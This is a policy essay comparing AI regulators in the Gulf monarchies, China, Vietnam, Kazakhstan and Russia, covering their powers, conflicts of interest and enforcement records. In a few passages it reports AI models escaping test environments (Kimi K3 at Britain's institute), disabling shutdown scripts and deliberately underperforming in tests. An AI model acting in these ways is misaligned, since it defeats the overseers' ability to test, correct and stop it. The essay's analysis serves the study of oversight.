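The UAE has AI bodies at two levels, because each of its seven emirates has its own government beneath the federal one. At the federal level, Omar Al Olama became minister of state for AI in October 2017, and his office wrote strategy and non-binding guidance. A 2018 federal decree-law gave the Cabinet, rather than his office, the power to relax rules for new technology. According to Al-Khalifa, the Cabinet may give an AI project an interim licence and temporarily exempt it from any federal law.

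Powers granted by decree may go unused, as the UAE Data Office shows. The president founded the office in 2021 through Federal Decree-Law 44. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) lists its powers to investigate complaints, audit companies and impose large fines, but Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) reports that it never became fully operational. In June 2026, the data protection law it was meant to enforce still lacked implementing regulations, and no authority had a clear mandate to supervise private companies.

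Abu Dhabi has most of the UAE's oil and AI investment. Its ruler, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, who is also president of the UAE, set up the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council through Law No. 3 of 2024. The council regulates AI projects, investment and research in the emirate and, according to King & Spalding, also steers AI infrastructure and investment there. Its first chairman was the ruler's brother, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who also chairs G42, and its early members included G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. In February 2025, Sheikh Mohamed reconstituted the council and appointed new members by a single resolution (Akin, *UAE President Issues Resolution Reconstituting AIATC*, 2025). Sheikh Tahnoun stayed on as chairman, but the ruler can remove him or any other member.

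In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid of Dubai, renamed an existing cabinet committee the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. Its chairman is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a brother of the president. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council* links the new name to a plan to move half of government services and operations to AI agents within two years. The council reviews draft laws, supervises projects that expand the use of AI, and sends recommendations to the Cabinet. It has no announced power to penalise anyone.

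On 14 June the prime minister approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, with Al Olama as its chairman. It reports directly to the Cabinet and absorbs Al Olama's old office, the dormant Data Office and the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it is responsible for "ensuring compliance across federal entities", which covers ministries but not AI companies. It must also raise the digital economy's share of national output.

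No founding decree-law for the AI authority appears to have been published by early December 2026. Such a law normally settles questions that an announcement leaves open. For example, the decree-law for the country's National Media Authority defined the powers of its head and let it own companies with the Cabinet's approval, according to UAE Legislation, the government's legal portal. Until a similar law is published for the AI authority, outsiders cannot know whether it may fine or own private developers.

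Since June there has been more talk about adopting AI than about enforcement. In August a parliamentary report found no clear national framework for using AI tools in official statistics (Bayoumi, *لحماية البيانات*, 2026). In October Al Olama revealed a "control tower" for following the decisions of AI agents, which could become a useful form of monitoring (Sky News Arabia, *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء"*, 2026). But he is also the official who would have to stop a dangerous project, and he told developers not to expect that when he said the same month that the UAE would not press the brakes on AI, a position he called balanced (Al Bayan, *عمر العلماء*, 2026).

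| Body | Founding act | Chairman | Reports to | Penalties | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAIA | Royal Order A/471, 2019 | Mohammed bin Salman | Prime minister (also Mohammed bin Salman) | Fines under the data protection law | Reportedly 48 data decisions, 2024–25 |
| UAE AI minister's office | Cabinet appointment, 2017 | Omar Al Olama | Cabinet | None | None |
| Abu Dhabi AI council | Law No. 3 of 2024 | Tahnoun bin Zayed (2025) | Ruler of Abu Dhabi | Unclear | None |
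| UAE ministerial council | Renamed by the prime minister, April 2026 | Mansour bin Zayed | Cabinet | None announced | None |
| UAE AI and Data Authority | Prime minister's approval, June 2026 | Omar Al Olama | Cabinet | Not yet defined | None |

### If the agency found fault with the ruler's company

Suppose that engineers at Humain discover that a new model can help users break into banks' computer systems, and that their managers want to release it anyway. An attempt by SDAIA to stop them would go roughly like this:

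1. SDAIA has to find out. Under the risk framework Humain assesses its own model, and nothing in a voluntary guide obliges it to send the results to anyone. An engineer could contact SDAIA privately, at some personal risk.
2. SDAIA has to find a rule that Humain has broken. If the model has also leaked customers' personal data, the data protection law applies. If it is merely dangerous, the framework offers no penalty, and SDAIA can only try to persuade.
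3. SDAIA's officials take the matter to their president, who answers to the board. The chairman of that board also chairs Humain.
4. The crown prince decides. He can order Humain to fix the model, or he can let the release go ahead. Only the king, his father, is above him.
5. If SDAIA does impose a fine, Humain can challenge it in court or simply pay. Even a doubled maximum of 10 million riyals would be small for a company that is building data centres worth billions of dollars.

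A ban would also affect other parts of the state. DGA Group notes that the Ministry of Commerce has adopted a cluster of Nvidia chips from Humain, so a regulator who shut down the company's services might have to justify the decision to a minister as well.

The same complaint about G42 would go through fewer steps. The Abu Dhabi council's staff would report the fault to Sheikh Tahnoun, who would have to judge a complaint against his own company. If he took no action, the staff could appeal only to his brother, the ruler. Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Both G42 and MGX are partners in Stargate, a planned five-gigawatt complex of data centres in Abu Dhabi, alongside OpenAI, Nvidia and other foreign companies.

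The federal route is a little more independent. Under its announced mandate, the AI and Data Authority cannot give G42 orders, but it can propose a law that would bind the company. Sheikh Mansour's council would review the proposal before it went to the Cabinet. The ruler of Dubai, who heads the Cabinet, has less at stake in an Abu Dhabi company, but the president, who would have to issue the law, is the ruler of Abu Dhabi. Outside the ruling families, the American government has some leverage over G42 through its conditions on chip exports.

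In both countries an agency can tell the chairman something he did not know, and he may well act on it, because a ruler has good reasons to want safe products from a company tied to his reputation. But the agency cannot overrule him if he has heard the evidence and wants to go ahead. Separating the chairmanships would help less than it might seem to, because the crown prince could still dismiss whoever took over SDAIA.

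### The case for a single chain of command

Defenders of these arrangements can point to the confusion that divided authority causes. Before June 2026, a company in the UAE trying to find out who regulated its data had to consider three federal bodies, one of which barely existed. Morgan Lewis regards the merger as a serious attempt to end that confusion, and thinks the conditions for enforcing the data protection law are now in place for the first time. Having one chairman over both regulator and developer also prevents disputes about who is responsible for fixing a dangerous model.

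The best evidence for this view comes from a comparison of the UAE with Kuwait, a monarchy of similar wealth where power was more widely shared. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025) is based on 62 public documents and interviews with 39 officials in the two countries. In the UAE, concentrated authority and credible sanctions helped turn pilot projects into hundreds of working services. Dubai's ruler, for example, required government departments to join a shared data system and made one office responsible for checking that they did. In Kuwait, each ministry could refuse to share its data, and parliamentary committees kept revising the privacy rules. Parliament and the Cabinet repeatedly discussed AI for transport, but no pilot began.

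Albous and colleagues measured how well governments adopt AI, not how well they restrain it. The sanctions in their Dubai example made departments use a system, but they do not show that anyone could have made the ruler stop using one. Some of Kuwait's delays were also a kind of oversight, because members of parliament kept citing Amnesty International's criticism of an intrusive Covid-19 tracing app whenever data-sharing bills came before them. Albous and colleagues conclude that efficiency serves the public only when enforceable safeguards back it up.

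Central control has not given companies much certainty about regulation. In a 2025 survey cited by Albous and colleagues, nearly 70% of 81 AI firms in the UAE named regulatory uncertainty as their main obstacle to growth. When one office can change the guidance quickly, companies may not know which rules will apply next year.

Kuwait may soon provide a better test. Its emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution in May 2024, shortly before the interviews began. If Kuwaiti AI projects now speed up, the defenders will have a stronger case about adoption. Extending that case to safety would require different evidence, such as faster action against harmful systems.

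*A Comparative Analysis of AI Governance* (AlSaud, 2025) compared 22 British policy documents with 16 from the UAE. The British documents more often included concrete tools, such as audit powers for regulators and ways for citizens to seek redress. In the Emirati documents, officials were accountable mainly to their superiors. Policy documents only state intentions, and British regulators do not always use their powers. Still, the study identifies the weak point of a single chain of command, which is that people have nowhere outside it to take a complaint about the person at the top.

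### Enforcement records that would settle the question

Rulers can create regulators that punish companies. The UAE has done so in its two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, which have their own commercial laws and courts. According to Morgan Lewis, the zones' data protection commissioners issue decisions and impose sanctions, unlike on the mainland. Foreign banks and investors chose the zones partly for their predictable law, so the rulers had a commercial reason to let the commissioners do their work.

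Qatar's Cabinet created an AI committee, but according to King & Spalding, the binding rules are in finance, where the central bank sets requirements for how licensed institutions govern and supervise AI. A bank that ignores them puts its licence at risk. The rules do not cover Qai, the main state AI company, because it is not a bank. Qai belongs to the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund that also owns about half of Qatar National Bank, which the rules do cover. The governor of the central bank has chaired the fund since 2023, so the official in charge of the rules also oversees Qai's owner.

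There appears to be no public decision against Humain, G42 or MGX, and sceptics predict that none will ever be made. A convincing decision would have to name the company and the breach, and impose a remedy that set the company back, such as delaying a product its chairman had already announced. If the company complied and the official who signed the decision still had his job two years later, other officials could reasonably conclude that they were free to issue similar decisions.

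Regulators in democracies do sometimes penalise central government, though the results are not always impressive. In 2021 Britain's data protection regulator fined the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, £500,000 for publishing the home addresses of people on an honours list. The two sides later settled on £50,000, but the regulator's finding against the department stood.

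The lack of a similar case in the Gulf is only moderate evidence that the agencies are powerless. The agencies are young, Humain has existed only since 2025, and the companies may have done nothing that called for a penalty. A ruler might also act on an agency's advice in private, so outsiders could mistake a success for inaction. If the draft policy takes effect, the Saudi register of AI systems could make this easier to judge, because anyone could check whether SDAIA had placed a Humain model in the highest risk tier and what the company had to do as a result.

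## AI oversight in one-party and presidential autocracies

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies, so a regulator in Beijing can punish one without accusing a relative of the ruler. The government has punished very large technology companies before. In 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking data rules. It is less clear that officials would punish a developer whose model was dangerous but commercially successful.

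### How Beijing divides the work

China has no single AI regulator. Party bodies set the direction, and several state agencies write and enforce rules in their own fields.

| Body | Place in the system | Main work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Party body under Xi Jinping | Direction of internet policy |
| CAC | State name of that commission's office | Chatbot filings, content and labelling rules, penalties |
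| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Cabinet ministry | Industrial growth, technical standards, ethics review |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Cabinet ministry, also the office of a party science commission | Research programmes and research ethics |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Cabinet planning agency | Investment and the spread of AI through the economy |
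| Ministry of Public Security | Cabinet ministry | Cybercrime and network security |

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important agency for a company launching a product. It is also a party office, so its officials have the authority of both the party and the government. The industry ministry and the planning commission want the companies it regulates to grow, and major AI rules usually need their signatures too.

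Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in mid-2026, adds the foreign ministry, the state security ministry and the army to the bodies with an interest in AI oversight. It concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The people who know how to test advanced models have no power to stop a release, which lies with officials who often lack that expertise. Washington has much the same problem, since its main testing centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

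### One chatbot's route to the public

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot. The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost every public chatbot. The process goes roughly like this:

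1. The company checks its training data and the chatbot's answers, or pays an outside firm to do so, and writes up the results.
2. It files this assessment with the cyberspace office of its province. It also hands over its user agreement, its instructions to the people who labelled its data, its list of blocked keywords and its bank of test questions.
3. Provincial officials read the file and put questions to the chatbot. If the answers satisfy them, they pass the file to the CAC in Beijing, which can test the chatbot again.
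4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the chatbot to a public list, and the company has to display the filing number. By the CAC's count, the list had 302 services at the end of 2024.
5. If officials find a problem, they return the file. The company then retrains the model or blocks more answers before it tries again.

A company's app may be removed from app stores if the company launches without permission or its chatbot later breaks the rules. If no other law sets a penalty, the Interim Measures allow warnings, public criticism, orders to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspension. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing used these powers to suspend a small AI writing site's writing function for 15 days after the site produced prohibited content.

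The pass marks come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published in February 2024. A national standard with much the same design replaced it in November 2025.

| What the tester checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
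| Answers to risky questions | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The test in the last row prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every sensitive question. Its questions cover topics such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, and the chatbot must give acceptable answers to nearly all of them.

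### Forbidden opinions and dangerous abilities

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out. A Chinese "safety test" may therefore have little in common with a British or American one.

The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The most prominent group consists of breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, promoting separatism or damaging the country's image. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

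The document mentions long-term risks, including models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for them. A company could fill its question bank without including any questions about how to grow a dangerous virus.

In tests for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, the tester tries to find the most harmful thing the model can do, for example by giving it hacking tools and a practice network to break into. A pass mark of 90% would make little sense, because one successful break-in out of ten may be enough to do serious damage. A refusal does not show that the model is safe either, because a user who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards and keep its abilities.

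Chinese institutions do run tests of this kind. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published results on frontier risks from tests that used software from Britain's institute, according to AI Frontiers. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, tracks the risks independently. Its *AI Safety in China* reports that the organisation's risk indices rose severalfold in August 2026 as several models crossed a key threshold.

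These testers can publish a bad result but cannot stop a model's release. In an interview summarised in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the law professor Zhang Linghan says that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its faults. The rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and on "timely reporting to the government". A developer that found a dangerous ability would therefore have to report it against its own commercial interest.

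Foreign testers may find a model's problems first. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A filing based on 1,000 questions and answers would probably not have revealed this behaviour. American models have also escaped from test environments, so the incident is not evidence that Chinese models are unusually dangerous.

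### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The obvious candidate to run such tests is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network, and "network" is the more accurate word. DigiChina lists eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
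- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, which sits under the industry ministry

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. When an international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, China was not one of its ten founding members and had no institute that could have joined. CnAISDA gave foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on safety at Shanghai's World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

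CnAISDA also advises the government, mostly through well-connected people. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, has warned that AI could eliminate humanity if people do nothing. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been CnAISDA's main public voice. A planning commission official has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, but its formal relationship with the state remains unclear.

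*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, though some of its members do so under their own names. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become China's institute, and forming a coalition spared the government from choosing among them. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* is more critical. It calls CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat and suggests that the government had not yet decided on its approach. The government may have been undecided and also wanted to avoid choosing one group.

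CnAISDA's members may have more influence through technical standards. In 2026 TC260's new working group on AI safety began meeting under Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and is a leading figure in CnAISDA. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, its vice-chairs come from CAICT, a police research institute and two state cybersecurity bodies. TC260 set the pass marks for chatbots, so this group could plausibly write a test for dangerous capabilities that the CAC would then make part of the filing. Such a test would restrain developers more than anything CnAISDA has done under its own name.

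### Rules on severe risks by late 2026

Official warnings have become much more specific since CnAISDA's launch. The best example is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the committee drew up under the CAC's guidance and released on 14 September 2026. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did badly in tests, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also raises the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can predict or control.

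The same framework calls for equal weight on development and safety but makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. It lists foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips. Officials could cite the framework either to restrain a developer or to push it to train faster.

Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Most of the new material on severe risks belongs near the voluntary end. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI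 safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started work on a safety benchmark for models, aimed at problems such as data leaks and false answers.

On 2 April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures on ethics review, the binding rule that comes closest to covering dangerous research. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) explains that universities, institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need another review by outside experts. This check comes earlier than the chatbot filing, which a company makes after training a model. But the company chooses its own committee or hires a service centre to do the review, and the reviewers approve a plan before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

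A general AI law might fill the gap, though officials have wavered on whether they want one. Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* describes a shift from a single statute towards amending existing laws. In October 2025 the legislature added general provisions on safe AI development to the Cybersecurity Law. By April 2026 three groups of legal scholars had published drafts of a full AI law, while two articles in state media argued against passing one so soon.

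On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, announced that the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of a model. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes" in which to try new products under lighter rules. As of early December 2026, these were still plans, and China appears to have no binding rule that makes a developer test for catastrophic capabilities and stop if the model fails.

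Few democracies require AI developers to pass a government test either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and carries penalties of up to $1 million, but it does not require such a test.

### Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Russia

Vietnam, the other one-party state, has passed the kind of general AI law that China is still debating. The National Assembly adopted the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers must classify their systems as high, medium or low risk and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any that are high or medium risk. High-risk systems must also undergo a conformity assessment, a check against technical requirements.

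Vietnam sets out most of companies' AI duties in one statute, with one ministry in charge, while China spreads them across many measures, each signed by up to ten agencies. But Vietnam's statute leaves much of the detail to government decrees, and the prime minister decides which systems go on the high-risk list, so the cabinet can make the law stricter or weaker without another vote. The risk classes depend largely on how people use a system, so the law fits a hospital's diagnostic tool better than a general-purpose model that turns out to be unexpectedly good at hacking.

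Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, created the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development by decree in September 2025 and signed an AI law on 17 November, which came into force in January 2026. The law sorts systems by risk, as Vietnam's does, and bans some uses, including covert manipulation and scoring people by their social behaviour. The ministry has to both develop and supervise the industry, and its minister is also a deputy prime minister. Tokayev also chairs an advisory council on AI, and a minister who wanted to block one of his AI projects would have no independent body to turn to.

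Russia has relied more on presidential acts than on a general statute. Vladimir Putin approved the national AI strategy by Decree 490 in October 2019 and revised it in February 2024. Sber, a state-controlled bank and one of the country's main AI developers, helped draft the strategy. In November 2025 Putin called for a national body to direct work on AI, and a presidential commission on AI development followed in early 2026. These bodies exist mainly to grow Russia's AI industry. A 2020 law also lets the government suspend some rules for companies testing new technology, much as the Emirati cabinet can.

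Only Vietnam and Kazakhstan have general AI laws with duties for private developers, and neither country has a frontier AI company. Their laws mostly govern products built on other countries' models. A government gives up little by passing such laws, and they are weak evidence of whether it would restrain a national champion.

### When a rule costs companies money

Chinese regulators can discipline developers. The CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in 2026 the CAC sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Mills writes for a minor news site, but the report fits the CAC's earlier record. ByteDance is one of China's most powerful technology companies. No comparable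 action against G42 or Humain in the Gulf has come to light.

Nearly all the known cases concern content, labels or personal data. There appears to be no public case of an agency delaying or withdrawing a Chinese model because it could help someone build a weapon or might escape human control.

Several rules have also been softened between draft and final text. The CAC's 2023 draft of the chatbot rules required generated content to be true and accurate, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version, signed by seven agencies including the planning commission and the science and industry ministries, called for effective steps to improve accuracy and dropped the fine. Singer and colleagues link the change to the party's wish to revive growth after the Covid-19 lockdowns. The new co-signers probably also pushed for softer rules, though the published texts do not prove it.

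The rule on AI companions, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026, was weaker than its draft in one respect and stricter in another. The draft had required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal. The final text calls for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or an emergency contact, which companies can manage more cheaply. But it also bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, which the draft had not done, and companies lost that market when the rule took effect on 15 July. The ethics measures also became stricter. Their draft had called for institutions to form a committee only "where conditions permit", and the final version removed that phrase.

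Growth therefore does not always take priority, but these were fairly easy cases because protecting children is popular and committees require few resources. Loss of control over AI is a harder case. The think tank that tested the coding models ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term.

Some developers have become more careful anyway. Concordia AI's briefs from autumn 2026 mention a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, new limits on Kimi's usefulness for cyberattacks and a new safety department at ByteDance. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials privately asked for these steps or the companies acted for their own reasons.

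An order to hold back the weights of a leading Chinese open model would be much stronger evidence. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of worldwide downloads over the past year, against 15.8% for American ones, according to research cited by 凤凰网. Officials treat that lead as a national success and would be reluctant to give up part of it. The order would have to name the capability that prompted it, because China introduced export controls on AI in 2026 and might hold a model back to keep it from foreign rivals. The evidence would be stronger still if the planning commission had objected and been overruled, or if the order came during an economic slowdown, when Chinese regulators have usually given way.

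## What rulers want from AI agencies and what the agencies can do

Whether a regulator can hold back a popular model depends partly on why the ruler wanted a regulator. A ruler trying to attract foreign investors needs an agency that issues clear rules quickly, and has little need for one that can halt a data centre. Rulers in the states described so far seem to have at least five motives for creating a regulator, and each would lead a ruler to grant different powers.

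| What the ruler wants | Powers worth granting | Powers worth withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Investment and chips | Fast permits, data protection, guarding imported chips | Delaying a flagship project |
| Control of information | Review before release, removal of apps and content | Publishing what reviewers find, examining the security services' own systems |
| A watch on rivals at home | Access to the data of ministries and companies | Access to the ruler's own circle |
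| No accident that could shake the regime | Testing, surprise inspections, emergency shutdown | Telling the public |
| Standing abroad | Publishing principles, hosting conferences | Fines, a large budget |

### Matching the motives to the agencies

The wish for investment explains a lot about the Gulf's AI agencies. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) examined the AI strategies of the six Gulf monarchies and found that all six hoped AI would reduce their dependence on oil and gas. They preferred "soft regulation", meaning strategies and ethical principles with no penalties attached. Rulers may add penalties when investors want them, as sometimes happens, for example in the UAE's financial free zones. But they have no such reason to let an agency delay Humain or G42, because investors are putting their money into those companies.

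China's internet regulator, the CAC, tests chatbots for forbidden opinions, as one would expect under a government that wants to control information. Almost as a side effect, Beijing now has an agency that knows about nearly all public chatbots and can punish their developers.

In the Gulf, the same motive is easier to see in what the rules leave out. Saudi Arabia's 2023 AI ethics principles generally prohibit mass surveillance, but Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* notes that the principles are not binding and that Gulf frameworks exempt security uses.

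Governments don't announce that they want to watch their rivals, so this motive is harder to document. Riyadh has put more than 1,600 AI-powered cameras in its parks and squares, and SDAIA, the Saudi data and AI authority, runs a national information centre that used to belong to the security apparatus. An agency with that much data could also make its head a rival to the ruler. A cautious ruler would therefore appoint a relative or keep the job for himself, as the Gulf monarchs have done, or divide the work among several agencies, as China has. China's division of labour also has an innocent explanation, since most of its ministries had these responsibilities long before AI became a concern.

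A ruler who cares only about staying in power should still fear some AI accidents. If a model emptied bank accounts or cut off electricity in the capital, people might protest. This motive would justify giving an AI agency most of the powers that safety advocates want, apart from publicity, but no agency in these states has all of them. China comes closest, with its official warnings about loss of control and its ethics reviews. Leaders may think the danger is remote, or they may rely on secret orders.

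The desire for standing abroad would explain why China created CnAISDA, its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Critics call the Gulf's ethics charters "ethics-washing", and Arab Center Washington DC argues that states have little incentive to empower institutions that would constrain them. That argument describes constraints on rulers well, but it is too strong for constraints on companies. Beijing willingly imposed a severe constraint on Didi through the CAC's fine.

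Inferring a ruler's motives from an agency's powers is risky, because one power can serve several purposes. The proposed Saudi register of AI systems would help a safety inspector, reassure a foreign bank and show the crown prince what every ministry was building. Elected leaders have many of the same motives, but a legislature or court can sometimes give an agency powers that the leader did not want it to have.

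### Staff, money and access to models

A ruler may sincerely want an agency that finds dangerous models and still fail to get one. Testing requires people who could earn far more at an AI developer. For comparison, Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. No AI regulator in Saudi Arabia, the UAE, China or Vietnam appears to publish comparable figures for model testing.

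Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens list a shortage of talent among the difficulties that the six Gulf monarchies share. Money is unlikely to be the main problem there. Their governments can hire foreigners, but an engineer whose residence permit depends on a state employer may hesitate to criticise a state company. China has plenty of specialists, but most work in institutes that cannot stop a release, as the previous section showed. Vietnam has no frontier developer from which a regulator could recruit.

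Access also limits what good testers can find. With an ordinary account, they can ask a finished chatbot questions. To find out what a model can do without its safeguards, they need the developer's cooperation or a copy of the model. To find out what happened during training, they need the developer's records. The CAC's filing process provides account-level access and some paperwork about training data. SDAIA's voluntary framework guarantees neither. When a Gulf ministry or a Vietnamese hospital uses an American model, the local regulator probably depends on whatever the American company agrees to show it.

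### Why officials hide bad news

Even an agency with good testers needs officials and developers to tell it where to look. Suppose a provincial official learns that a local laboratory's model has escaped from its test environment. If he reports it, the laboratory may have to close and the province may miss its growth target, in which case he would lose, say, 3 points of career prospects. If he hides it and his superiors find out, he would lose 10. He will tell the truth only if he thinks the chance of discovery is above 30%.

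Now suppose the ruler becomes worried about AI and doubles the penalty for having an incident, from 3 points to 6. The official will report an incident only if the chance of discovery is above 60%. Punishing incidents more severely can therefore mean that the ruler hears about fewer of them, unless he also gets better at detecting lies. Autocrats find this harder because fewer people dare to expose a lie. Saddam Hussein's subordinates, for example, misled him about Iraq's weapons programmes. The official's superior may also prefer not to know about an incident if he would share the blame.

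Soviet officials faced an extreme version of this problem. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the Soviet government executed the civil servants in charge of the 1937 census because their results were unsatisfactory.

Martinez (2021), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite measurements of light at night to estimate how far autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. Places tend to give off more light as their economies grow, and a government can't easily fake this. Martinez compared the growth in light with official GDP growth in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using Freedom House's ratings to distinguish democracies from autocracies. If all governments were equally honest, the same growth in light should on average go with the same growth in reported GDP, but autocracies reported more.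 Martinez's main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

Countries with different industries may produce different amounts of light for the same growth, but the gap remained after Martinez allowed for many such differences. Its timing also suggests manipulation. In a 2018 draft, Martinez found a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Chan found that democratic governments also over-report growth, and that an overstatement of around 1% was associated with a 0.5% increase in support for the incumbent.

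But Martinez's study cannot show whether the rulers themselves were deceived. Governments report GDP to their citizens and foreign lenders, so a ruler may have ordered the exaggeration himself. China's air-pollution figures are better evidence, because the central government wanted to know the truth and depended on local officials who had reasons to hide it.

### What automatic monitors found in China

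Before 2012, Chinese cities measured their own air pollution and sent the results to the central government, which did not validate them. Local leaders' careers depended partly on these results. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a system that transmitted readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares readings of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city joined the system. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, so a sudden jump in the readings could not have come from new equipment.

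Reported PM10 rose immediately by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation, and the increase lasted. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the air had not become dirtier. The jump in reported PM10 was even larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that waited for the government's deadline. This suggests that cities did not cause the jump by choosing to switch when pollution was about to change anyway.

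Not every city cheated. Greenstone and colleagues could make separate estimates for 74 cities, and 33 of them had a statistically significant increase in reported PM10. Under-reporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air, as one would expect if officials lied more when the truth would hurt them more. Officials also seem to have lied mainly about PM10, which determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time. Readings of nitrogen dioxide, which seldom affected the index, rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide readings showed no significant change.

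Automation did not end the cheating. Some officials had staff spray water near the sensors or stuff cotton into them, so in 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private companies, and the cities did not pay them for this work. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities then began giving other contracts to the company that monitored them. The probability that a city had done so rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a contract, reported pollution fell but the satellite measurements did not. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the improvement from the 2016 reform.

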